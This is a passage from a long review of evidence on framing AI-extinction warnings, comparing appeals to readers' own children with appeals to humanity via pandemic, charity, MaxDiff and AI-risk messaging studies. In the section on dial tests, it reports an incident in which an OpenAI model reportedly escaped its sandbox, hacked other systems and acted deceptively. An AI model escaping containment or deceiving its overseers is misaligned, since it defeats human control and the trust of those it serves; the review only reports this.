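The most recent review that pools such experiments slightly favours messages about people close to the reader. Grimani, Antonopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational effectiveness of prosocial public health messaging to reduce respiratory infection risk*, found 36 randomised trials from 11 countries and combined 21 of them. Messages about protecting other people raised intentions to take precautions by 0.09 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.14). They conclude that messages mentioning loved ones did particularly well and that messages about protecting oneself had weaker and less consistent effects, but they rate the certainty of this evidence as low. Their search ended in March 2022, so they could not include the six-country vaccine experiment, in which the family slogan mostly failed.

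An effect of 0.09 SD is small, and it mostly reflects the benefit of reading a message at all, because most comparison groups read nothing or a neutral text. The difference between two good messages is probably even smaller, so an experiment comparing "your children" with "everyone" might need thousands of readers for each version to detect it.

### A danger that one person can reduce

Nearly all the pandemic messages recommended something readers could do on their own, such as wearing a mask to lower the chance of infecting a parent. Those messages therefore didn't show how people respond to a threat to their family that they can't reduce alone. AI warnings usually describe that kind of threat, which parents can reduce only by joining many other people to press for a law or a treaty.

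Staying home in a pandemic can protect a person's own family far more than political action on AI can. Suppose that by staying home for a week, a man cuts his mother's chance of catching the virus from 2 percent to 1 percent. Now suppose that a woman's letter to her legislator has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether an AI law passes, and that the law would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Her letter makes her daughter safer by one chance in 100 million. If her daughter's safety were her only concern, she would do better to spend the evening checking the brakes on the girl's bicycle. But the letter makes all eight billion people safer by the same amount, which is equivalent to saving 80 lives on average, and a message about "your children" leaves out almost all of that benefit.

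Few people do this calculation, and many might feel no more strongly about 80 lives than about one. The calculation also matters little for a survey question, because a parent gives up nothing by telling a pollster that they support the law for their daughter's sake. But it does suggest that if an own-children framing has a weakness, researchers should look for it in actions that take time or money. A parent who takes the warning seriously may still reasonably decide that their own letter or donation will not save their child.

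Some evidence from the pandemic favours appealing to larger groups when a problem is collective. *Message Framing Effects on Individuals' Social Distancing and Helping Behavior* (Ceylan and Hayran, 2021) found that people in Turkey and the United States were persuaded more by messages about benefits to society than by messages about benefits to themselves. The difference was greater among people who feared the virus less and felt less control over what happened to them. Ceylan and Hayran propose that such messages create a feeling of joint responsibility, because everybody's precautions protect everybody else. Many people who hear an AI warning also feel little fear and little control over the outcome. But joint responsibility for a virus still involves things each person can do at home, and the study compared society with the self rather than with the family.

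Collective action also depends on people passing a message on. A Chinese trial, *Collective Value Promotes the Willingness to Share Provaccination Messages on Social Media* (2022), found that people were more willing to share vaccine messages about the benefit to everyone than those about the benefit to the individual. A parent moved by a warning about their son might find it too personal to post, though nobody seems to have tested this.

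### A danger that threatens everyone equally

COVID-19 was far more dangerous to a grandmother than to a healthy thirty-year-old, and it rarely killed small children. The words "your family" could remind a thirty-year-old of someone at much greater risk than themselves, which was a new reason to be careful as well as a more emotional one. This may partly explain why some family messages worked in the pandemic. An AI catastrophe that kills everyone puts parent, child and stranger at the same risk, so the words "your children" add no information about who is most at risk.

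The same fact could also mean that the pandemic experiments understate the effect of mentioning children. Picturing an elderly father would not normally activate a reader's parental care motive. Even when researchers mentioned children, they included them in a list. In *Effect of communicating community immunity on COVID-19 vaccine-hesitant people from ethnically diverse backgrounds* (2022), one version of a British vaccination letter asked readers to protect themselves, their community, and vulnerable friends and relatives "such as your children, your parents or your grandparents". No comparison with that version could isolate the effect of the word "children".

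Many pandemic messages also described the reader as a possible source of the harm. The Danish reminder about loved ones warned "you may infect them", and the people on the Irish posters had infected others without knowing it. Guilt about making a relative ill is a strong reason to stay home, but it doesn't apply to AI warnings unless the reader works at an AI company. Capraro and Barcelo's messages are the better guide for AI warnings, because they presented the virus as a threat to the family without suggesting that the reader would bring it home. Their family message had no reliable effect.

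Their data also suggest that a message may matter much less than a law. In counties that required masks, people who had read only the baseline message rated their intention to wear one at 8.06 out of 10 on average. In counties without a requirement, people who had read the community message, the most successful of the four, averaged 6.85. That gap of 1.2 points is three times the estimated effect of the community message, though the rule may not explain all of it, because counties that required masks probably differed in other ways, such as how badly the virus had hit them. Good messages could still persuade some people to wear masks where no law required it, whereas an AI warning can reduce the danger only by changing what governments and companies do.

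None of these experiments tested whether a message about the family made people more willing to support a mask law or a lockdown, which would have been a much closer parallel to AI policy. Lunn and colleagues came closest when they asked whether it was acceptable for other people to use public transport, let their children play outside with friends or visit a parent for tea. Of the people who saw the official poster, 34 percent gave the strictest answers, compared with 41 percent for each of the new posters. Thinking about the victims therefore seems to have made people slightly stricter about what others should do, and seeing one victim or many made no difference.

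## Tests of messages about AI risk

In the best-known test of warnings about AI itself, Americans found messages about children much more compelling than messages about extinction. The test can't isolate the effect of the own-children framing, because the researchers treated harm to children as one of AI's present dangers, so the messages differed in hazard as well as victims. Other experiments varied the tone of an extinction warning, the type of harm or the number of victims, and their results suggest that people's response depends heavily on things other than whose death a warning describes.

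### How MaxDiff ranks messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to test their argument against campaigning on extinction. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which people repeatedly pick the most and the least compelling item from a small set. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing a random four of the 18 messages, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

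An invented example shows how this produces a ranking. Suppose 100 people see the same four messages and choose as follows.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 15 | +25 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Weapons | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35 |

Each message's score is the number of people who picked it as the most compelling minus the number who picked it as the least compelling. Because each person picks one of each, the scores sum to zero, and some message has to come last even if all four are persuasive.

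People can call every message persuasive on a rating scale. MaxDiff forces them to choose, which reveals preferences that a scale might hide. But it can't show how much a message changes what people do. Suppose that 20 percent of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 32 percent after reading the jobs message, and 26 percent after reading the extinction message. The extinction message would raise signatures by 6 percentage points and still come last. It could get the same score if it cut signatures to 15 percent.

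In the real survey, Trippenbach and colleagues averaged the scores of the three messages on each theme. Jobs came first, and children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children scored about equally well, but those about mental health varied a lot. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average.

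In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their full results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. That fits earlier polling in which young adults worried most about AI ending the human race. A campaign aimed at students therefore has less reason to avoid the subject than one aimed at the whole country.

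The results for the children theme give limited support to the idea that people respond because they are thinking of their own child. The theme appealed most to older people, particularly those aged 65 and over with adult children, and more to women than to men. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people of grandparents' age are especially worried about what AI will do to society. A 70-year-old could well be thinking of a grandchild. But people without children ranked the theme second, so much of its appeal must come from concern for children in general. Parents may still have scored it higher than non-parents did, because a theme can rank second in two groups that score it very differently.

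Respondents were also predicting what would move them, and the Irish pandemic posters showed that people are not always good at this. An extinction message might seem far-fetched when people compare it with three others, but reading it on its own might make them uneasy enough to sign something.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their paper sets out a strategy for mobilising the public over AI. The researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, so they have no obvious reason to want messages about it to do badly. They hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety tests and independent audits that also restrain more dangerous systems. But they chose the three sentences that represented extinction, and if those were poorly written, they would have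 come last whatever people thought of the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that 18 messages cover only a small part of what a campaign could say.

### Separating the victim from the hazard

Trippenbach and colleagues describe risks to children as tangible and already part of people's lives. Participants in their focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose suicides the press linked to chatbots. A warning about such deaths involves different victims from an extinction warning, and the harm is also nearer, more familiar and much easier to believe. Any of these differences could explain why people preferred the warning about children.

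Researchers could separate the two main explanations with a two-by-two design, which pairs each of two hazards with each of two victims:

| | Own child | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm | "AI chatbots could harm your children this year." | "AI chatbots could harm people everywhere this year." |
| Extinction | "AI that its makers cannot control could kill your children." | "AI that its makers cannot control could kill every human being." |

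Each participant would read one of the four messages, chosen at random, or nothing about AI. The next table shows two patterns such a study might find. The numbers are invented average ratings, from 0 to 100, of support for a limit on AI training.

| Message | If naming the child always helps | If it helps only with present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Present harm, own child | 62 | 62 |
| Present harm, humanity | 58 | 54 |
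| Extinction, own child | 57 | 53 |
| Extinction, humanity | 53 | 53 |

The MaxDiff survey roughly compared the first row with the last, and the message about children leads by nine points in both patterns. But the two patterns imply different advice for campaigners. In the first, rewriting an extinction warning to mention the reader's children gains four points. In the second, it gains nothing, perhaps because parents can picture a chatbot hurting their child but not an AI takeover.

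A study needs only the two extinction messages to test which framing of extinction works better. Showing that naming the child helps more with one hazard than with the other requires more readers, because that estimate combines the chance errors of four averages. If the two effects differ by 0.1 SD, the study would need about 3,100 readers per message, compared with 1,600 for a comparison of two framings. With four messages, that is more than 12,000 readers in all.

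### Extinction warnings compared with no warning

Experiments with control groups have found that extinction warnings raise concern. These warnings came last in the MaxDiff survey, but it had no control group, so the result does not show that they fail.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three tests, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The table shows how the existential-threat group's ratings differed from the control group's.

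| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1–10) | | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |

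Reading five headlines made people take the existential threat a little more seriously, and Hoes and Gilardi got a similar result when they repeated the test. The rise was small, a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the reading took very little time. In the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and could have been due to chance.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms such as biased software and misinformation. The only sign of this was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

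A campaign can therefore probably mention extinction without making the public care less about the risks chatbots pose to teenagers. Lawmakers may still be unable to pursue both issues at once, because they have limited time and may feel that one AI bill is enough. Hoes and Gilardi's article also focuses on how people judge the risks rather than on which laws they support.

Johanna measured support for policies in an Oxford master's dissertation and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and the fourth was a control group. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or if it escaped their control. One covered only the dangers, one took a hopeful tone and described efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

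The frightening article did the most to raise both people's estimates of the risk and their support for a six-month pause in AI development. Nine percent of its readers rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share of its readers who rated the risk as extremely low was a third of the control group's.

Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Participants said whether they wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Average support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences among the three could easily be due to chance. Support was also higher among people who felt more fear, thought regulation would work, or found their article credible. Participants found the frightening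 article less credible than the others, which may have reduced the support that fear would otherwise have produced.

This matters for the own-children framing because naming a child may both raise fear and lower credibility. A parent who feels that a campaigner is using their daughter to frighten them may stop trusting the rest of the message. To keep parents from feeling helpless, a warning could probably include a workable remedy without losing support. Readers of the hopeful article, which described ways of reducing the danger, supported regulation at least as much as readers of the frightening one.

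However, the dissertation is weak evidence for any particular cause. People who were already anxious about AI may have both felt more fear and wanted more regulation. The study also used only one article for each tone, as a commenter on the forum pointed out, and the articles may have differed in other ways. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. But the study had a control group, and in that respect it is a better guide than MaxDiff to whether an extinction message persuades anybody.

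Wilson described a simpler pilot study on the same forum, in which people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Afterwards, 52 percent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because people who read an article for a researcher can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Still, the article seems to have persuaded people by explaining why a very capable system would be hard to control, which a sentence about the reader's children does not do.

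### Which harms make people willing to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered British trial with 3,467 adults to test how willing people were to act after reading about different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

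In some ways this is stronger evidence than the MaxDiff survey against leading with extinction, because participants had time to read about a harm and some of them took an action at the end. But the index seems to be relative, since the top harm scored exactly 100. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it motivated people much less than environmental damage did, not that only 14 percent of people were willing to act. The score also doesn't show how extinction compares with no message at all.

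Extinction came last in both studies, but jobs came first in the American survey and far behind the environment in the British trial. One reason is that Trippenbach and colleagues had no environmental theme that could have beaten jobs. Another, according to the essay, is that people can worry about a harm without wanting to campaign against it. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups support this, since participants cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and seldom connected the risk to politics. If parents think the same way, they may respond to a warning about their children by buying parental controls rather than campaigning.

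The success of messages about environmental harms is some evidence against the view that the victim's identity matters most. People typically complain that a data centre will use local water and raise electricity bills, and they can object to that without picturing their own child. Such complaints concern something happening now, in a known place, that a council can stop. The essay contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but the petition did have a definite target.

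The trial did not test messages about children, but some of its other findings are more favourable to them. According to the essay, people were readier to act when they were concerned for others, especially those they felt responsible for, and few people feel more responsible for anyone than for their own child. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and a threat to a child could provoke plenty of it. The essay's author expects messages about children to do well, citing teenagers' use of AI companions and parents' fears about them, but these are again present harms.

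Extinction can rank near the top when researchers ask a different question. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, American adults rated possible reasons for not developing advanced AI, and "replacement" and "extinction" came top. The Institute campaigns for limits on AI and organised the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of questions. But the difference between the questions may explain the disagreement without any bias. People who think today's products are harmless could find extinction a poor reason to sign a general petition about AI and still find it an excellent reason not to build something far more powerful. In the same poll, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could show that it was safe.

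A campaign for age limits on chatbots has little reason to mention extinction, but a campaign against superhuman AI can hardly avoid it. Describing extinction as a threat to "your children" would be most useful in a campaign against superhuman AI, but nobody has tested that framing for this purpose.

### One victim, described vividly

Another experiment compared stories about a single victim of AI with statistics about harm to many people. The researchers wrote both versions for each of several AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. The 1,794 participants came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each read one version about one risk, and rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

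All the stories raised concern, and those about one person raised more. Readers also found these stories more vivid, and the researchers' analysis suggested that this was why they raised more concern. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in the future. The others came from news reports. This suggests that warnings about a catastrophe that has not happened yet can move readers if they can picture somebody suffering from it. But people already understand how a nerve agent kills, so an AI takeover might be much harder to make vivid.

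The experiment supports putting a person in an extinction warning, but it does not show that the person should be the reader's own child. The victims were strangers, and they still made a difference. A parent may picture their own son more easily than any stranger, perhaps so easily that the writer need not describe him. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the message about the AI therapist failed, which is a reason not to assume that every story works. That message was one sentence with a speaker nobody knew, whereas participants in this experiment read a whole story. A slogan that mentions "your children" is closer in length to the failed message.

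The researchers measured only concern. A text can make people feel more for its characters without changing their views on policy, as the climate letters did.

### When something real happens

Mentioning a child gives sceptics no new reason to believe an extinction warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports something that did. It covers two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a speech to show how they are responding to each part.

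The speeches began with present problems, including lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. They then moved to future catastrophes and finished with six proposed policies. These included having the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks, making companies report worrying incidents and requiring a "kill switch" for emergencies.

In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaign for these measures may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill their children or anyone else. Conservatives preferred the specific policies to the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. These objections are about government, so naming different victims in the warning would not answer them.

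The same does not necessarily apply to stricter measures. A person might want testing, incident reports and an emergency switch for any powerful technology. An indefinite halt to large training runs would require giving up much more, and people would probably accept that only if they believed the danger was extreme. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

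The first round was less successful at making catastrophe believable. The speech cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details emerged of what Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed-off testing environment, then hacked other systems and acted deceptively. The second speech replaced the executives' warnings with this story.

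Engagious found that the story was very persuasive. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Warnings that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, including to conservatives. The second speech gave participants evidence that an AI system could get out of its makers' control. The incident had not killed anyone, and nothing in Engagious' account suggests that the speech connected the catastrophe more closely to participants' own families.

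The comparison between the rounds is not a controlled experiment. Focus groups are small, the participants talk to one another, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two speeches. The second speech also had other changes that might have helped. For example, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. But the participants' reactions that Engagious reports were about the incident, and the finding fits the reasons people gave in 2023 for rejecting the statement on extinction.

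British dial tests also suggest that the victim is only one part of a persuasive message. According to *UK Compass*, which covers tests of five messages about policy, the strongest ones named who was responsible, the choice they were making, what was at stake and what to do about it. "Your children" and "all of humanity" describe only what is at stake, so a warning that lacks the other three parts may be weak with either phrase.

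### The trial nobody has run

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to compare "your children" with "humanity" as the victims of the same AI catastrophe. The 2026 experiments come close. The British trial varied the harm. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varied whether briefing packets described AI systems in human-like terms. It also included a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale dangers, but only to check whether one reading session could change people's views. Powdthavee and colleagues varied whether the person in danger was the reader's own child and found no detectable benefit, but their letters were about the climate.

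The AI studies therefore can't rule out an advantage for the own-children framing. They suggest it would be smaller than the gap between children and extinction in the MaxDiff survey, because several other things seem to contribute to that gap. The harm to children is happening now, people can picture it, and they have seen evidence of it in the news. An extinction warning that mentions the reader's children has none of these features unless its author supplies them.

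The framing may also work better on some people than on others. For those who don't believe AI could cause extinction, the Hugging Face story seems a better starting point than a message about their own child, while others believe it but do nothing. In The Argument's poll, 25 percent of American voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Only about 2 percent thought it likely and ranked AI that high, so most voters who prioritised AI had other reasons.

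The 25 percent already accept the forecast but don't feel that it should affect how they vote or spend their time. Thinking about their own children could plausibly change that, but it might equally have no effect if they have already thought about their families. A trial could recruit parents from this group, show each version of the warning to half of them, and ask them to rank the issues that will decide their vote.

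Such a trial would be cheap. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants for message experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom. It is unclear whether 1,600 is the total or the number in each country, so recruiting 3,200 people to compare two extinction messages would cost between about $13,000 and $26,000. Recruiting only parents who already expect extinction would cost more, because researchers would have to screen out most volunteers.

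## Whether people respond to the number of lives at stake

A warning about "your children" draws attention to two or three deaths and leaves out about eight billion others. Critics can fairly object to this, but the omission matters little if people who read "all of humanity" don't respond to the larger number either. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people respond more strongly when more lives are at stake, which they call scope sensitivity, using birds, hungry children and the end of the world. Some of their best-known results have held up poorly when other researchers repeated the work.

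### Paying to save birds

In the most famous test, from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and several colleagues asked shoppers at two American malls how much their households would pay to stop migratory birds dying in ponds of waste oil. Some shoppers read that the plan would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average offers were about $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold rise in the number of birds raised the average offer by only about a tenth.

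Payments could hardly have risen in proportion to the number of birds, because a household that offers $80 for 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 for 200,000. The questionnaire also described the birds as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the whole population. These shares would have looked small and similar to someone who thinks in percentages.

The study was also part of a dispute over money. Desvousges was testing contingent valuation, a survey method that estimates the value people place on public goods simply because those goods exist. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, the method was increasingly used to appraise damage to nature, so oil companies stood to pay less if it lost credibility. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a paper that disputes the claim that such surveys generally miss differences in scope, notes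 that Exxon sponsored a collection of research critical of the method, and that Desvousges and others testified for oil and chemical companies before a government panel on it.

Researchers later turned from asking whether people respond to scope to asking how large a response is enough. The panel had listed inadequate responsiveness to scope among the faults that would make a survey unreliable. In 2012, Desvousges and two other economists applied that standard to a survey with a statistically significant scope effect and judged the effect too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), some of whom had run the survey, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics had misinterpreted the survey. The bird study is therefore an extreme case, since people can respond to larger numbers, though perhaps much less than proportionally.

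### One child or eight

Experiments on giving to children in need suggested that people may even give less when more lives are at stake. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, told Israeli students about either one sick child or eight who would die without a drug. Saving the one child or all eight would cost the same total, 1.5 million shekels. Some students read only that the children were ill, while others also learned their names and ages and saw their pictures.

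Students who knew nothing about the children offered an average of 47 shekels for one child and 44 for eight. Students who saw names and pictures offered 84 shekels for one child and 43 for the group, which was made up of the same eight children other students saw one at a time. In a later experiment, 78 students could give away the ten shekels they had just earned or add more of their own. They gave an average of 6.4 shekels to a single child and 3.2 to the eight, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. They also felt more distress about the single child.

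In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at an American university $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One appeal showed Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger. Another gave statistics on food shortages that affected millions of people in four African countries, and a third combined the two. People gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia alone, $1.14 after the statistics alone, and $1.43 after both.

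The average gift of $1.43 when Rokia's story appeared with the statistics suggests a risk in warning about "your children, along with everyone else". If Small and colleagues are right, adding the wider toll can weaken the appeal of the child without making people care about the toll. They found something similar when they taught people that a single identified victim attracts more giving than statistics do. Gifts to Rokia fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts after the statistics hardly changed.

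The decline may start with the second child. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked Swedish students to help Rokia, a boy called Moussa, or both. On average, students said they would give 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to the pair. When other students had real money to give, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5 kronor, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third experiment, the same people considered one, two and eight children, and their average gifts fell from 24.9 to 23.4 and then 21.3 kronor. Sensors on their cheeks also recorded less activity in the muscle used for smiling, which Västfjäll and colleagues interpreted as a loss of the good feeling that comes with helping.

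### Larger studies and smaller effects

Those experiments each had about 80 to 250 participants, few enough that the published effects could be exaggerated. A meta-analysis that pooled 41 tests of the identifiable victim effect found an average correlation of 0.05, or roughly 0.1 SD. The effect was reliable mainly for a single victim, or for appeals with particular features, such as a photograph of a child in poverty.

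Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, argue that even 0.05 is too high. When they reanalysed the pooled studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to 0.002. They also repeated the Rokia experiment and found no effect. *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in FORRT's database of repeated studies, lists theirs as the only recorded attempt and classes it as a failure. In their study, whether the victim was identifiable explained at most about 0.3 percent of the variation in donations, compared with 6 percent in the first experiment by Small and colleagues. Donations in the new study were hypothetical, whereas people in the original were holding five real dollar bills, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain the loss of so large an effect.

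Another team also failed to replicate Kogut and Ritov's result. In 2019, they gave 1,835 Americans nearly the same story and photographs and asked how much of an imaginary $5 they would donate. Neither the number of children, one or eight, nor the inclusion of names and pictures reliably changed the amount. Many participants offered the full $5, which may have partly hidden an effect, but participants overall also reported no more distress about one identified child than about eight.

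A separate meta-analysis, *Helping one or helping many?*, pooled 95 samples with 13,259 people and still found that larger groups of victims drew less help. It deserves some weight because it combined results from many teams, but an average of published studies will be too high if studies that found no effect went unpublished. The size of the effect may also depend on the reader. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found that sympathy for environmental causes faded with larger numbers only among non-environmentalists. Perhaps "eight billion" would likewise weaken sympathy only among people who don't already worry about AI.

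Much of this literature agrees that help does not grow with the number of victims. Eight children attracted no more money than one in Kogut and Ritov's experiments, the Swedish ones or the large American replication. Similarly, the Irish pandemic posters showing a chain of infections made people no more cautious than those showing one vulnerable person. Writers of AI warnings therefore can't count on a child's story to work better than a statistic, although stories of one victim did in an experiment on AI risks. But they have as little reason to expect that a bigger number will bring more support.

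### When saving one person saves everyone

In the charity experiments, money for Rokia did not go to anyone else, so sympathy for her could draw help away from millions of people. But a law that prevents extinction protects everyone, so a mother who supports it only for her daughter's sake helps protect every other child just as much.

One of Västfjäll and colleagues' experiments shows that the effect of a named victim depends on whose interests the victim shares. They asked 559 American students to choose between two responses to a leaking chemical train. Plan A had equal chances of causing 60 or 40 deaths, an average of 50. Plan B had equal chances of causing 150 deaths or none, an average of 75. About half the students chose plan B, apparently because they liked the possibility that nobody would die. In another version, students saw a picture of John Davis, a chemical engineer who would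 die even if plan B went well, and only 34 percent chose that plan. Adding him moved people towards the plan that would kill fewer people on average, although he barely changed the expected number of deaths.

A named victim can therefore help people choose the better policy for a larger group when the same policy protects both the victim and the group, as a policy that prevents extinction would. But parents who think only of their own children may choose badly when they can protect them separately, for example by moving to a remote place, or when a government must divide its money between AI and a disease that kills many people but not their children.

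"Everyone" may also be easier to grasp than "eight billion." Small and colleagues describe earlier research in which people responded more readily to the proportion of a group that would die than to the number of deaths. Ten deaths seem terrible in a village of 200 but negligible in a country of many millions. Extinction would kill 100 percent of the group, so the word "all" in "all of humanity" may convey the scale even if the number means little to readers.

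Presenting many people as a single unit may also help. Västfjäll and colleagues told some students that the children they could help belonged to one family, and showed the children together in one photograph.

| Children | Described as unrelated | Described as one family |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31.8 kronor | |
| Two | 25.9 kronor | 32.9 kronor |
| Eight | 20.0 kronor | 32.1 kronor |

Students pledged about as much money to eight siblings as to a single child, and 60 percent more than to eight unrelated children. Each group had only about 26 students and the money was imaginary, so the result needs repeating. If the result holds, a warning about "your family" or "your children" would be no weaker for naming several people at once. A warning about humanity might work better if it described humanity as a single group with a shared past, though readers may find it harder to see eight billion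 strangers as a unit than eight children in a photograph.

### Killing almost everyone and killing everyone

A drawback of thinking in proportions is that it makes a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people seem nearly the same as one that kills everyone. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly all of us would rank them in that order, from best to worst. He asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99 percent war or the one between that war and extinction.

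With today's population, the 99 percent war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and extinction would kill only 80 million more. Someone who counts those deaths will find the difference between peace and the 99 percent war far greater than the difference between that war and extinction. Parfit expected most people to give that answer but thought it was wrong. Survivors of the 99 percent war could rebuild, while extinction would remove every generation that might have followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated the number of future lives at 10 million billion or more, over a million for each person alive now.

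Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked the public a version of the question in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 percent to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, 80 percent dead and 100 percent dead. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Schubert and colleagues count those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

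Different people received different versions. One was about zebras instead of humans. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In a third, participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its people but not from extinction. In the last, humanity would have a long future without war, crime or depression if it survived. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad.

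| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | |
| Nobody can have children | 47% | 29% (could be chance) | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. Of those who saw the plain question and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad. People who write extinction warnings probably hold a similar view, and may wrongly assume that "humanity" makes readers think of a lost future as well as many deaths.

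Most people seem to concentrate on the victims. In the versions about zebras and sterility, they could think more about what would come afterwards, because they feel less for zebras and sterility kills nobody. A message about the reader's own child would presumably focus them even more on immediate deaths. That would matter if a government had to choose between preventing a disaster with many survivors and preventing extinction. But only about one person in five holds Parfit's view without a prompt, so a message about the reader's children could lead at most a fifth of the public to abandon it. A message that mentions only humanity fails to convey the loss of the future to the other four-fifths.

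A longer humanity message could do better. The reminder was only a few sentences long, and it raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 21 points among Americans and 27 among Britons. The instructions told participants what to bear in mind, though, so some of the rise may have come from them guessing which answer the researchers wanted. Promising an almost perfect future produced larger gains, but campaigners can't honestly promise that. Half the British adults and most of the Americans who saw the reminder still disagreed with Parfit, and inattention may not have been the only reason. In an earlier survey by the same team, Americans were lukewarm about the idea that a new happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

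People in that survey still rated the need to prevent extinction at 6 out of 7. They could feel this strongly simply because extinction would kill everyone they know.

### Important, but behind law and order

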